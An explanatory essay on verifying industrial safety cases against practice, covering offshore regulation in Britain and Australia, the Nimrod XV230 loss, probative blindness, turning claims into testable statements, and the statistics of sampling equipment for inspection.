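# Checking whether a safety case matches practice: verification before acceptance, audit after it, and incident investigation

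## What a safety case commits an operator to

A safety case is a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The operator, the company that runs the system, writes the case, and a regulator reads it and decides whether the operator may go ahead. British and Australian law requires safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations, and regulators have also used them, sometimes called "safety reports", for nuclear plants, chemical works and railways. A safety case is useful only if it matches the installation it describes, so regulators also have to check that it does.

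On a platform that receives gas through a pipeline from a neighbouring field, one hazard is that a fire breaks the pipe and the gas in it then feeds the fire. One barrier is an emergency shut-down valve, which cuts the platform off from the gas. Saying that the valve exists proves little, so the case sets a performance standard for it. An illustrative standard would require the valve to close fully within 30 seconds of the alarm signal and leak no more than a stated amount once shut. The evidence might be the maker's test certificate, the results of timed closures every six months, and the maintenance log. Australia's *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024* set similar requirements for any facility that receives petroleum by pipe. The case must describe how the operator would isolate each pipe in an emergency and specify how often the operator will inspect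 and test the shut-down valves.

The valve is a safety-critical element, meaning equipment or software whose failure could cause a major accident, or whose job is to prevent or limit one. Peter Wilkinson's *Safety Cases* (2002) explains that performance standards can apply to people and procedures as well as equipment, and can be qualitative. Wilkinson, then an official in the Australian government's offshore safety section, was writing mainly about British experience. He argues that without such standards, neither the operator nor the regulator can measure how well anything is working.

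Even for this one valve, the operator makes commitments about what people will do as well as how the equipment will perform. The valve must close in 30 seconds, and somebody must test it every six months. If the crew skips a test, practice no longer matches the case, even though the valve may still work perfectly. Testing it monthly would also depart from the case, though nobody would be worse off.

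A full safety case repeats the exercise for every hazard that could lead to a major accident, and describes the management system that keeps the barriers working. The result can be very large, and Wilkinson mentions older nuclear installations whose cases ran to thousands of documents. Australia's offshore regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), asks operators to describe documents such as emergency plans rather than submit copies, according to its *The safety case in context* (2022). Many of the commitments in a safety case therefore rest on descriptions of the crew's procedures rather than the procedures themselves.

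### Who writes it, who judges it, and by what standard

The operator writes the case because it creates the risk and knows the plant. As Wilkinson puts it, a regulator can never be there all the time. He also thinks most of the benefit comes from writing the case. While preparing its case, one operator found long stretches of pressure-relief pipework with no emergency shut-down valves, and spent about £6 million on modifications. Workers also have a part because they know what happens in practice, and an Australian operator must show NOPSEMA that it consulted them effectively.

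The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) judges safety cases in Britain, and for oil and gas it does so jointly with the Secretary of State. NOPSEMA judges them in Australian Commonwealth waters. Both ask whether the operator has reduced risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). NOPSEMA explains this as adopting available and suitable control measures until cost, difficulty or some other drawback outweighs the benefit of the next one. The level of risk that counts as ALARP therefore varies, because a measure may be practicable on a platform still being designed but not on one that has been at sea for thirty years.

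Wilkinson gives an example of how much judgement this leaves. On one offshore gas platform, the main export pipeline ran through a corridor beside the accommodation block. The operator used quantitative risk assessment, which puts numbers on the likelihood and consequences of accidents, to argue that the risk did not warrant any modification. Good engineering practice suggested otherwise. Moving the pipe or building a separate accommodation platform was not reasonably practicable, but the operator did strengthen the blast walls and pipeline supports and fit a system that automatically releases pressure in an emergency. Although competent people could argue at length about whether that was enough, an inspector can settle the narrower question of whether the blast walls are as strong as the safety case describes.

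### Origins

In Britain, nuclear plants were the first to need safety cases. Each plant needs a licence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, and a standard licence condition requires the licensee to produce and maintain an adequate safety case. The chemical industry followed after two accidents. At Flixborough in England in 1974, several tonnes of cyclohexane escaped after a badly executed modification to the plant, and the explosion killed 28 people. The Seveso disaster in Italy in 1976 prompted a European directive, and British regulations of 1984 then required manufacturers to write safety reports on their own sites. The offshore industry still had no such requirement in July 1988, when an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 men. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry. His central recommendation, according to HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations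 (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* (2006), was that the operator or owner of every offshore installation should prepare a safety case and submit it for acceptance. He did not think the document would be enough, and the statement to Parliament on his report, in Hansard (1990), records his further recommendation that operators regularly audit whether they are keeping to their own safety management systems and that the regulator review and audit that work. Australia considered the Cullen report and adopted its own safety case regime.

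### The duty to conform

Older safety law came in two styles. A prescriptive rule tells the employer exactly what to do, such as having an appointed person test every safety device on a power press after setting the tools. A goal-setting rule states the result, such as fencing every dangerous part of a machine securely, and leaves the method open. The safety case combines the two, with the state setting the goal and the operator writing the detailed rules for reaching it. Once the regulator accepts the case, the operator's description "becomes the law", in Wilkinson's words, and operating in any other way is an offence. Inspectors can therefore check what the operator does against specific commitments that it wrote.

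*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015) set out the current British rules for the territorial sea and the continental shelf. Regulation 17 bars an operator from running a production installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. Regulation 28 requires the operator to ensure that people follow the procedures and arrangements in the current case wherever these may affect health, safety or the environment. An operator facing prosecution has two defences. One is that following the procedure would not, in the circumstances, have been in the best interests of health and safety, and there was no time to revise the case. The other is that someone else's breach of a related duty was at fault and the operator had taken all reasonable precautions. The law firm Burness Paull's *New 2026 CCUS and hydrogen rules for offshore* (2026)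 reports that the regime has also covered offshore carbon storage and hydrogen production since 6 April 2026.

Australia's current rules, which took effect in June 2025, are more direct. Section 2.45 of the *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024* prohibits anyone from carrying out an activity at a facility in a way that contravenes the safety case in force. The offence is one of strict liability, so a prosecutor need not prove that anyone meant to break the rule. The criminal penalty is 100 penalty units (a unit is a sum of money that the government adjusts over time) and the civil penalty is 1,000. Under section 2.48, a worker who fails to comply with a safety requirement that applies to them also commits an offence. An operator can ask NOPSEMA for written consent to depart from the case, which NOPSEMA may give only if it is satisfied that no significant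 new or increased risk will follow.

In both countries the duty applies to the current version of the case, which the operator must keep up to date. NOPSEMA's *Safety case lifecycle management* (2025) describes the case as a "living" document that must truly reflect the facility's safety arrangements. British operators must review the case thoroughly at least every five years, and Australian operators must submit a revised one on the same cycle. Significant changes require an earlier revision, but smaller ones can go through the operator's internal procedures without a new submission.

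The operator's duty covers only what the safety case says. An inspector can check a commitment to "test the valve every six months" more easily than one to "maintain the valve properly". Wilkinson recalls that HSE's inspectors at first pressed for a great deal of detail, partly because they could not easily enforce general statements. The documents grew longer, and the operators' own staff found them less useful.

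### What acceptance does not mean

*The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, HSE's internal guidance for inspectors on the predecessor of the 2015 regulations, describes acceptance as a matter of professional judgement which "does not mean that the installation is safe". Acceptance means that the document contains the required information and makes a reasoned case. Where the law requires an operator to "demonstrate" something, HSE takes the word to mean "show" rather than "prove". HSE may even accept a case despite evidence that the operator is breaking safety law on a major hazard, provided that the case includes an improvement plan for each failure.

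According to the same page, HSE bases acceptance on the case's contents and any clarifications and amendments the operator supplies during assessment, and "No verification is involved." HSE therefore treats an intentionally misleading case as a serious contravention. It tells inspectors to enforce the duty to conform only for significant matters, not for oversights and details that pose no serious risk.

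Wilkinson reports that regulators do a good deal of verification before accepting some cases, especially for new installations or large changes to old ones. The difference between his account and the guidance is smaller than it looks, because a regulator can visit a site while assessing the document, and the law now provides for independent specialists to examine equipment and designs. But the guidance is right about what acceptance certifies. Under section 2.29 of the Australian regulations, neither acceptance of a case nor compliance with it reduces the operator's general duties to protect people at the facility.

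### Mismatch in both directions

A regulator can verify a safety case, meaning check that the installation and how it is run match the document, at three points. It can do this before acceptance, as part of its decision; after acceptance, by inspecting and auditing the working site; and after an incident, by comparing the case with what happened. According to Wilkinson, regulators differ in how much they verify before acceptance and how much they leave until later, but they always do some verification because they have learned from experience that the installation does not always match the case.

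A mismatch is any difference between a safety case and practice on site. Wilkinson observed that some poor installations submit cases that make conditions look rather better than they are, while some well-managed installations submit poor cases that do not do justice to the site. The site and the document can each be good or poor, which gives four combinations.

| | Document makes a strong case | Document makes a weak case |
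|---|---|---|
| **Well-run site** | Match. The regulator accepts a true description, and later checks bear it out. | Mismatch. The document undersells the site. The regulator may reject a sound operation, or accept a case that leaves good practice out. |
| **Poorly run site** | Mismatch. The document flatters the site. The regulator may accept it, and people on board live with risks that look controlled on paper. | Match. The weaknesses show on the page, and the regulator can reject the case or demand changes. |

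An assessor who only reads the safety case can tell which column it belongs in, but not which row. A safety case that describes practice as better than it is is the more dangerous error. Wilkinson believed that accidents usually happen because operators fail to meet the standards they set themselves in their safety cases, and seldom because an accepted control could never have worked. He based both this and his remark about mismatch on his experience as a regulator, and gave no figures for either.

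A safety case that describes less than the operator actually does is mostly harmless in the short run. But it leaves the operator free to do less later, because the duty to conform covers only what the case describes. Suppose the crew on the gas platform tests its valve every month, but the case commits the operator to only one test a year. A new manager could cut eleven of the twelve tests without departing from the case.

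## Why good sites write weak cases and poor sites write reassuring ones

Wilkinson did not explain why good sites can have weak safety cases and poor sites reassuring ones. Reassuring cases for poor sites are much better documented, because inquiries examine the paperwork of operations that failed. The fullest account concerns a British military aircraft.

### Nimrod XV230

RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of Charles Haddon-Cave's independent inquiry, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling, run into a bay low in the fuselage and met a duct carrying very hot air. If so, the design was at fault, because the valve that released the fuel and the duct that ignited it were both working as designed, according to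 the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*. The Nimrod design had gained the duct in about 1969, an air-conditioning unit fed by the duct in about 1979, and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

From September 2002, regulations required a safety case for military aircraft. According to Haddon-Cave's figures, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the Nimrod's safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the Ministry of Defence group that supported the fleet, was responsible for the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

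According to the inquiry's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, so the percentages cannot be added. Both included the risk of a catastrophic fire at the hot-air duct, which the project called Hazard H73. Many of the unfinished entries had only a vague recommendation for further work. The inquiry found that, at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task and deliberately did not disclose how much remained open.

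Neither of the other two parties caught this. The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ's representatives signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that they did so during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable". The day after the inquiry reported, BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures (*Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, 2009).

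The finished case was also wrong about the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority lists these errors among others:

| According to the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay. | The bay had neither. |
| The hot-air duct operated only while the engines were starting. | It operated routinely throughout the flight, to supply the air conditioning. |
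| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside it. | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was absent from some parts. |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours. | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006. |

The first error may have discouraged people from thinking harder about fire, since a suppression system sounds like a convincing answer. The case also missed the danger of the fuel valve just forward of the bay. Earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape from it during refuelling, run back along the fuselage and get in through the joints. In November 2004, while the case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

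He concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. Such judgements are easier after an accident, but several of the errors could have been found before it. Someone looking into the bay could have seen that it had no suppression system, and anyone who flew the aircraft could have corrected the entry about the duct. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, helped write the case, and very few people there knew it existed.

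### What makes a case too reassuring

The Nimrod safety case drew too little on the people who used the aircraft, and outside authors working from drawings easily make the same mistake. They describe the plant as designed, which may differ from the plant as built and from what the crew now does. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for Britain's nuclear inspectors, lists authors' unfamiliarity with the facility as a common reason for invalid claims. At the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a senior railway inspector described the use of consultants to produce safety cases as "completely ineffective". A checker can test an author's familiarity with the site by going through a few pages with the people who operate the equipment. If the operators keep correcting statements about everyday use, the author probably spent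 little time there.

An author may also copy text from another site's case, including details of that site's equipment and assumptions. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York whose work the Military Aviation Authority summarises, warned organisations to be concerned when every safety case in a field starts to look the same. Shared wording alone is weak evidence of copying, because two platforms built to the same design should have much in common. A valve number that matches no valve on the platform, or a procedure that names a job nobody there holds, is much stronger evidence.

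People may start writing a safety case already convinced that the system is safe. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which reduced the safety case to a paperwork exercise. The Office for Nuclear Regulation describes similar cases as reflecting a "good news culture", in which writers play down uncertainty, cite expert judgement that nearly always supports the existing design, and defer unsolved problems to a plan without firm dates. The checker should look for unwelcome findings and for options that the operator considered and rejected. An analysis of an old installation that finds nothing worth improving is suspicious because, as Wilkinson observes, few operators would claim that theirs is perfect.

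Risk calculations can make a weak argument look rigorous. Analysts have plenty of data on how often ordinary valves fail, but Wilkinson doubts how well those rates apply to the very large, individually made shut-down valves on offshore platforms. An analyst who uses them gets a precise figure that may not be accurate. Nuclear inspectors have seen operators justify doing nothing with impressive calculations based on insufficient or unreliable data, with no warning in the summary that managers read. They have also seen authors introduce an unsupported assumption early in a case and treat it as fact later. The remedy is to trace the important numbers to their sources and check whether the data came from similar equipment in similar conditions. Comparing a number with the site's own maintenance records is often quicker, and would have shown that the Nimrod's leak rate was wrong.

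Even an accurate case goes out of date as insulation wears and crews modify equipment, and a series of small changes may add up to a large one that nobody has assessed. The signs are modifications and incidents that appear in the site's records but not in the case, and staff who cannot find the case or have never needed it. The full Nimrod case was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

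### Why a sound site may submit a weak case

The evidence on this side is thin, and the explanations are plausible ones without a documented example like the Nimrod behind them.

The simplest reason a good site writes a weak case is that its staff know things nobody has written down. A technician may know that a particular valve closes slowly in cold weather and check it more often in winter, while the case mentions only an annual test. An independent survey of Britain's offshore industry, cited by Wilkinson, found that some operators first formalised their safety management systems under the safety case rules. They had evidently been running platforms on unwritten practice, though the survey does not establish how good that practice was. A checker can ask several people separately how they do a task. If their answers agree, give more detail than the case and match the maintenance log, the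 problem is probably in the written case rather than the practice.

A small writing budget tends to produce an uneven document. The author treats a few hazards thoroughly and covers the rest in a paragraph each, or refers to good engineering reports without explaining what they show. The assessor should ask for those reports. If they exist and answer the questions, the document is inadequate but the plant may be safe. A large budget does not prevent the opposite problem, a reassuring case for an unsafe system, as the Nimrod safety case shows.

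Authors may also not know what the regulator needs to see. An engineer can describe every barrier on a site accurately without explaining why they are enough. According to the Military Aviation Authority, HSE's reviewers have found assertions in place of reasoned argument. Nuclear inspectors have met authors who thought that meeting a numerical risk target was enough, when the law also requires any further measures that are reasonably practicable. The operator may well have taken all of those measures. If so, it should be able to supply the missing argument quickly once an assessor points out the gap, whereas a poor site is more likely to promise future work.

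A weak safety case can still do harm at a good site. Knowledge that isn't written down is lost when staff leave, and nuclear inspectors treat persistent faults in safety cases as a sign of underlying problems in how the operator produces them.

### Comfort without information

*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) separates assessment, finding out how safe something is, from assurance, demonstrating its safety to others. Regulators usually assume that an activity able to demonstrate safety would also have revealed danger. When that isn't true, the activity suffers from "probative blindness", meaning it gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems".

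They looked for examples in the official reports on four accidents: the battery failures on Boeing 787 airliners in 2013, the *Deepwater Horizon* oil-well blowout in 2010, the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, and four deaths in an Australian home insulation programme in 2009 and 2010. They listed the safety activities in each report and kept only those that took place, that people expected to be informative, that had a bearing on the accident, and that left decision makers' beliefs unchanged.

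Some of these checks could not have found the defects they were looking for. The maker of the 787's batteries scanned every battery for stray debris and wrinkled windings, but at a resolution too low to show either. On *Deepwater Horizon*, the test did reveal the problem. The crew lowered the pressure in the drill pipe to check whether the cement was keeping oil and gas out of the well, and the pressure rose again, which meant the cement was not keeping them out. The crew attributed the rise to a "bladder effect", repeated the test on a different pipe and accepted the second result. In the insulation programme, the paperwork left officials worse informed. Industry representatives had warned them about poor training and the danger of electrocution, but the official risk register left out training, competence and workplace safety.

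Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that encourage this blindness. The Nimrod was not one of their four cases, but it fits several of them, including a strong prior belief in safety, a shift of purpose from safety to compliance, and separation between the analysts and the people who operate the system. The other four conditions are a strong desire for certainty, too little capacity to do the work properly, defining success as finding no problems, and difficulty responding to any problems found. Rae and Alexander call their causal claims cautious hypotheses. The caution is justified because they chose accidents that had good records, so the study cannot show how often similar checks find danger and prevent an accident.

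Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, use the term "enabling device" for a written plan or risk assessment that lets work begin, for instance by satisfying a contract. A safety case that a regulator must accept before production starts has the same function. They argue that such documents can become speculative, make assumptions look more real by putting them on paper, and let people feel they have solved a problem when they haven't. Eventually managers may manage the document instead of the risk. For example, when the ministry's team classified H73 as tolerable, it changed the entry without changing the aircraft. The paper is theoretical and does not estimate how common this is.

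Wilkinson gives the best reasons to doubt that safety cases are mostly paperwork. The pipework changes are one example of what preparing a case can achieve. Another operator, anticipating safety case regulations, built a separate accommodation platform and joined it to the main complex with a 70-metre bridge, choosing the length from the predicted effects of a pipeline failure. Some onshore chemical operators found while preparing their reports that they could store less hazardous material, and did so before HSE had examined the documents. A 1995 study by Aberdeen University also concluded that the offshore regulations had improved safety, and a 1999 follow-up reached the same conclusion. Wilkinson concedes that major accidents are too rare to show quickly whether safety cases prevent them.

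Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended that the military write its own, give front-line staff a major role, and rename them "Risk Cases" so that nobody starts by assuming safety. Writing a case in-house does not guarantee that it is sound, since the ministry's own team misclassified H73. Wilkinson's examples differ because the analysis led the operator to change something. An assessor can ask every operator what it changed on the site while preparing its case, then inspect the change.

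### How much a document reveals

If sound sites often write weak documents and poor sites often write acceptable ones, an acceptable document may be little evidence that a site is sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator oversees 1,000 sites, of which 80% are sound. Sound sites produce an acceptable document 70% of the time and poor sites 50% of the time. The regulator then receives acceptable documents from 560 sound sites and 100 poor ones, so an acceptable document raises the probability that a site is sound only from 80% to 85%. Of the 340 sites with weak documents, 240 (71%) are sound, so a regulator that treated a weak document as proof of a poor site would usually be wrong.

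Suppose each site also undergoes an on-site test, which sound sites pass 90% of the time and poor sites 20%. Suppose too that, among sites in the same condition, those with good documents are no more likely to pass than the others.

| Document | Site test | Sound sites | Poor sites | Chance that the site is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Not done | 560 | 100 | 85% |
| Weak | Not done | 240 | 100 | 71% |
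| Acceptable | Pass | 504 | 20 | 96% |
| Acceptable | Fail | 56 | 80 | 41% |
| Weak | Pass | 216 | 20 | 92% |
| Weak | Fail | 24 | 80 | 23% |

A site that has an acceptable document and passes testing has a 96% chance of being sound. If the document is weak but the site passes, the chance is 92%, which is still higher than for a site with an acceptable document and no test.

The test distinguishes sound sites from poor ones better than the document does. A sound site is 1.4 times as likely as a poor one to produce an acceptable document (70% divided by 50%), but 4.5 times as likely to pass the test (90% divided by 20%). The regulator starts with four sound sites for every poor one. Multiplying by these ratios raises that to 5.6 after an acceptable document and 25.2 after a pass, which is the 96% in the table. Poor sites would pass a completely blind check, in Rae and Alexander's sense, as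 often as sound ones, so its ratio would be 1 and a pass would leave the odds unchanged, however much work went into the check.

The 96% figure holds only if poor sites with good documents are no more likely to pass the test than other poor sites. They may well be more likely to pass, since an operator skilled at writing reassuring documents may also be skilled at preparing for inspectors. If poor sites with acceptable documents passed the test half the time, a site with both an acceptable document and a pass would have a 91% chance of being sound.

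## Turning a safety case into claims that can be tested

A check on site is useful only if a poor site could fail it. Few sentences in a safety case can be tested this way as written, so the checker has to rewrite the important ones as statements about the site that could prove false. The case for the gas platform might say that "emergency valves close within the required time". This leaves out most of what an inspector would need to measure it, although it sounds precise.

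### Choosing the claims that matter

The checker works backwards from the conclusion, asking which statements would overturn it if they were false. If the conclusion is that the people on board have adequate protection against a fire fed by a pipeline, one such statement is that the valves close fast enough, because the fire calculations assume that the gas stops flowing after 30 seconds. Others are that the detectors will pick up the fire and that the valves will survive the heat long enough to close.

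Potter and Holroyd's *Offshore critical barrier identification; management of their continuing suitability and their verification* (2017) describes an HSE pilot that chose its targets in a similar way. Specialists from several disciplines read an operator's safety case, performance standards and verification reports to find two or three possible events with very serious consequences that the operator seemed to be managing badly, preferably ones peculiar to that installation. They typically met twice before briefing the inspector who would visit. For each event, they wanted a "line of sight" from whatever could start the accident, through the safety case and the equipment, to the tests the operator and its verifier carried out. The paper reports better understanding and lower risk as a result, but gives no figures.

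They also give an example of what a list of claims can leave out. The drilling rig *Interocean 2* sank while under tow around the time of the Piper Alpha disaster. Its stability assessment used general criteria for damage from a collision with a ship. In the actual accident, the towline failed, and cargo shifted and sheared off deck vents that led to a very large central space. An inspector might have confirmed every figure in the assessment without finding this danger.

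A checker who works only from the document will test only what its author thought of. Incident records and conversations with the crew can help the checker find what the author missed. In *LC14 Safety Documentation* (2019), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects operators to feed events and near misses back into their safety cases as a "reality check" on the assumptions.

### Tracing one claim

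Before anyone can trace the sentence about the valves, the operator has to explain which valves it covers, how far they must close and when timing starts. Suppose the platform has 20 of them and the operator agrees to this version: "Each of the 20 emergency shut-down valves closes fully within 30 seconds of the alarm signal." Timing from when the valve begins to move, instead of from the alarm signal, would leave out any delay in the electronics.

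The checker then links the claim to a barrier, a performance standard, a person and a record. The barrier is the shut-down system, and its performance standard is the 30-second limit. The person is whoever must act when a valve is slow, and the operator should be able to name a job rather than a department. The record is the result of each six-monthly test, filed under the valve's number. *SECEs Its time for a rethink* (2022), a presentation for the Institute of Corrosion (ICorr), includes a performance standard for emergency isolation that lists the required performance, the operator's check and the verifier's check in adjacent columns, so that an empty cell shows where nobody is checking.

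Maintenance records often lack the detail needed to test a claim. According to HSE's *Safety critical elements good repair and condition*, maintenance routines often leave out the "right questions" about equipment, or staff do not record the answers properly. An entry reading "valve tested, OK" is evidence that someone worked on the valve, but not that it closed in 30 seconds. Under HSE's *Inspection of Loss of Containment (LOC)*, a guide for inspectors on preventing oil and gas leaks, a test record should include the closing time, any faults, the tester's name and the date.

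Jamieson and Yasinskiy (2023), in *Revealing weak signals of potential major accidents in the North Sea*, found similar problems in 147 letters that HSE sent to 56 companies after offshore inspections. The letters contained 1,062 instances of non-compliance. Recurring problems included performance standards or tests without clear pass or fail criteria, and maintenance systems that did not match the performance standards. Jamieson and Yasinskiy, who work for a safety consultancy, do not say how many letters raised each problem, so their analysis cannot show how common each one was.

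Next, before looking at the evidence, the checker writes down what would show the claim to be false. One valve that takes 31 seconds would be enough. A valve that nobody has tested for nine months would breach the separate commitment to test every six months, but it would not show this claim to be false. The checker should also decide in advance how to treat awkward results. If a valve takes 40 seconds at the first attempt and 25 at the second, the claim is false, because in a fire only the first attempt counts. The crew of *Deepwater Horizon* explained away one bad pressure test and accepted a second, which is harder to do when somebody has already written down what a bad result means.

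Even if all 20 valves pass, 30 seconds may be the wrong limit. HSE's *Verification that safety critical elements are 'suitable' at the commencement* says that verification on a running platform has to consider changes in design standards and operating conditions, not just maintenance as some operators had assumed. If a new field has raised the pressure in the pipeline, a valve could close on time and still let too much gas through.

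### Choosing how to check

The checker can examine documents or records, interview people, watch them work, or run a live test. Each method can miss something.

| Method | How to use it on the valves | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Compare the 30-second limit in the case with the design calculations and the test procedure. | The present condition of the valves. |
| Record | Read the latest closing times for all 20 valves. | Tests that somebody signed for but nobody did, and valves that are missing from the maintenance system. |
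| Interview | Ask a technician how to time a closure and what happens when a valve is slow. | Faults that nobody has noticed, and the difference between a good answer and good practice. |
| Observation | Look at the valves and watch a routine test. | Internal damage, and what the crew does when no inspector is there. |
| Live test | Trigger the alarm and time the closure. | Faults that appear only in a real emergency. |

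HSE's inspectors use these methods together. They ask control room operators what a safe operating limit is, why it has that value and what they would do if the plant exceeded it. They watch real shift handovers, then question the incoming staff to find out how much of the information they understood. Contradictions between the findings of two methods are especially useful. HSE's examples include improvements that an operator has marked as complete but never made on site, and alarm settings that differ from those in the register.

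A live test is usually the best evidence about equipment, but HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains why periodic tests sometimes miss hidden faults. Testing would destroy some components, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder. Staff cannot test others in the usual way while the plant is running, or without exposing themselves to high pressure or toxic material. Some kinds of failure cannot be tested for directly, and sometimes the test method is not thorough enough.

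A common weakness in testing the valves would be to check that they close but not how long they take. Valve Magazine (2017) points out that a failing component can then make the response too slow without anyone noticing. The connection between a sensor and the process it monitors can also fail, and a test that begins with an electronic signal to the valve would miss that. A full-loop test checks every link from the sensor to the valve.

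Even a full-loop test takes place on an undamaged platform. HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)* (2006) says operators should allow for emergency systems having to work during a fire, after an explosion or under water. The checker can't test the valve in a real fire on the platform, so they have to rely on fire-resistance certificates and check whether the valve still has the protection that the certificates are based on.

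Closing a valve on a working pipeline can also stop production, so it makes sense to read all 20 records first and then test only a few valves live, during a planned shutdown if possible. The checker can then compare the live results with the records. If a valve closes in 29 seconds when its last recorded time was 18, it has passed, but either its condition has changed or the record is unreliable.

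### Claims too vague to fail

A claim cannot be tested if every possible observation would support it. "A strong safety culture is maintained" is harder to test for this reason, since an operator can cite few incident reports as evidence of a strong culture, or many as evidence that its staff feel free to report.

The checker can press for a better version by asking what would be different on the platform if the culture were weak. HSE gives its inspectors concrete things to find out, such as whether anyone has shut down the installation over a safety concern in the past year, whether senior managers discuss major hazards when they visit, and whether staff have ever looked at the safety case. ONR suggests asking whether managers are willing to delay a programme when problems arise with the safety case, and whether the operator can give examples.

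After such a conversation, the operator might commit to a claim such as "Anyone on board can stop a job over a safety concern, and the platform manager replies in writing within seven days." The claim would be false if a concern got no written reply within seven days, or if a scaffolder stopped a job and his supervisor, without dealing with the concern, ordered him to carry on. The new claim covers much less than the old one, and an operator could meet it and still have a poor safety culture. But an inspector can check it, and the operator can add other testable claims.

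A year without a shutdown may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody dared to stop production, so a checker who counts shutdowns also needs to know how often there was a reason to stop. If the control system's data show that pressure exceeded its safe limit 12 times, the checker can ask what the crew did each time. For a similar reason, HSE tells inspectors to be concerned if an operator's own monitoring finds few deficiencies.

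### How much detail to demand

Turning every sentence into a testable claim would make the case easier to enforce but, like the early British offshore cases, less useful to the operator's own staff. Wilkinson thought the number and detail of performance standards should depend on the size of the risk. He also reports that operators later made their cases easier to use by producing electronic versions or good summaries.

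For the valves, the safety case should give the 30-second limit, the permitted leakage and the interval between tests. If the limit appeared only in an internal procedure, a manager could relax it without the regulator knowing. The technician's step-by-step instructions can stay in the maintenance system, so that the operator doesn't have to revise the case whenever somebody improves their wording. Similarly, HSE's 2006 principles required a self-contained case with enough detail to make its arguments convincing, and did not let an operator merely refer to another document for anything essential to those arguments.

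ONR encourages its inspectors to find out whether the people who need a safety case have tried using it. On the platform, a checker could ask the technician who tests the valves to find their closing time in the safety case. If that takes half an hour, the figure isn't helping the technician, even though it may be enforceable.

### Sampling

A checker can read the records of 20 valves in an afternoon, but a platform has far more equipment, so someone has to choose which items to check. Random selection lets the checker draw conclusions about the items left out. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has long faced the same problem in company accounts. An earlier version of its sampling standard required that every item have an opportunity to be selected, so that the auditor could expect the sample to represent the whole.

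Suppose that a share *d* of the items is faulty and the checker picks *n* of them at random. The chance of finding at least one fault is about

1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*

because (1 − *d*)^*n* is the chance that every item picked is sound. If 10% of the items are faulty, a sample of 22 gives a 90% chance of finding a fault. To work out the sample needed for some other chance *P*, divide ln(1 − *P*) by ln(1 − *d*) and round up.

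A regulator may examine only some of the topics in a safety case in depth, and a small sample can easily miss deficiencies. If one topic in five is deficient and the regulator draws three at random, it has a 49% chance of picking at least one deficient topic.

The formula treats each pick as if the checker had put the previous item back, which makes little difference with thousands of items but matters with 20. If *D* items out of *N* are faulty, the exact chance is

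1 − C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways of choosing *n* items from *N*. With two faulty valves among the 20, a random sample of 14 has a 92% chance of including at least one of them. The approximate formula would call for 22 valves to reach 90%, which is two more than the platform has.

Showing that failures are rare takes far more work. A checker needs 299 tests in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a valve fails less than 1% of the time. If the valve failed 1% of the time, the chance of *n* tests in a row without a failure would be 0.99^*n*, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. At two tests a year, one valve would need about 150 years. The 20 valves together would need seven and a half years, provided they are alike and the tests are independent. Ten successful tests of a single valve, which take five years, rule out only failure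 rates above about 26%.

Operators can combine results from several platforms to get a larger sample, but the platforms may differ. Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, found that its barrier indicators for 2025 varied significantly between facilities.

These calculations assume that the checker recognises every fault in the sample. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* warns that an auditor can examine every item and still miss an error, because the procedure was unsuitable or the auditor did not recognise the error. If a test reveals only half of the faulty items, the 22-item sample's chance of finding a fault falls from 90% to 68%. Restoring the 90% chance would take 45 items, so improving the test may take less work than checking 23 more items.

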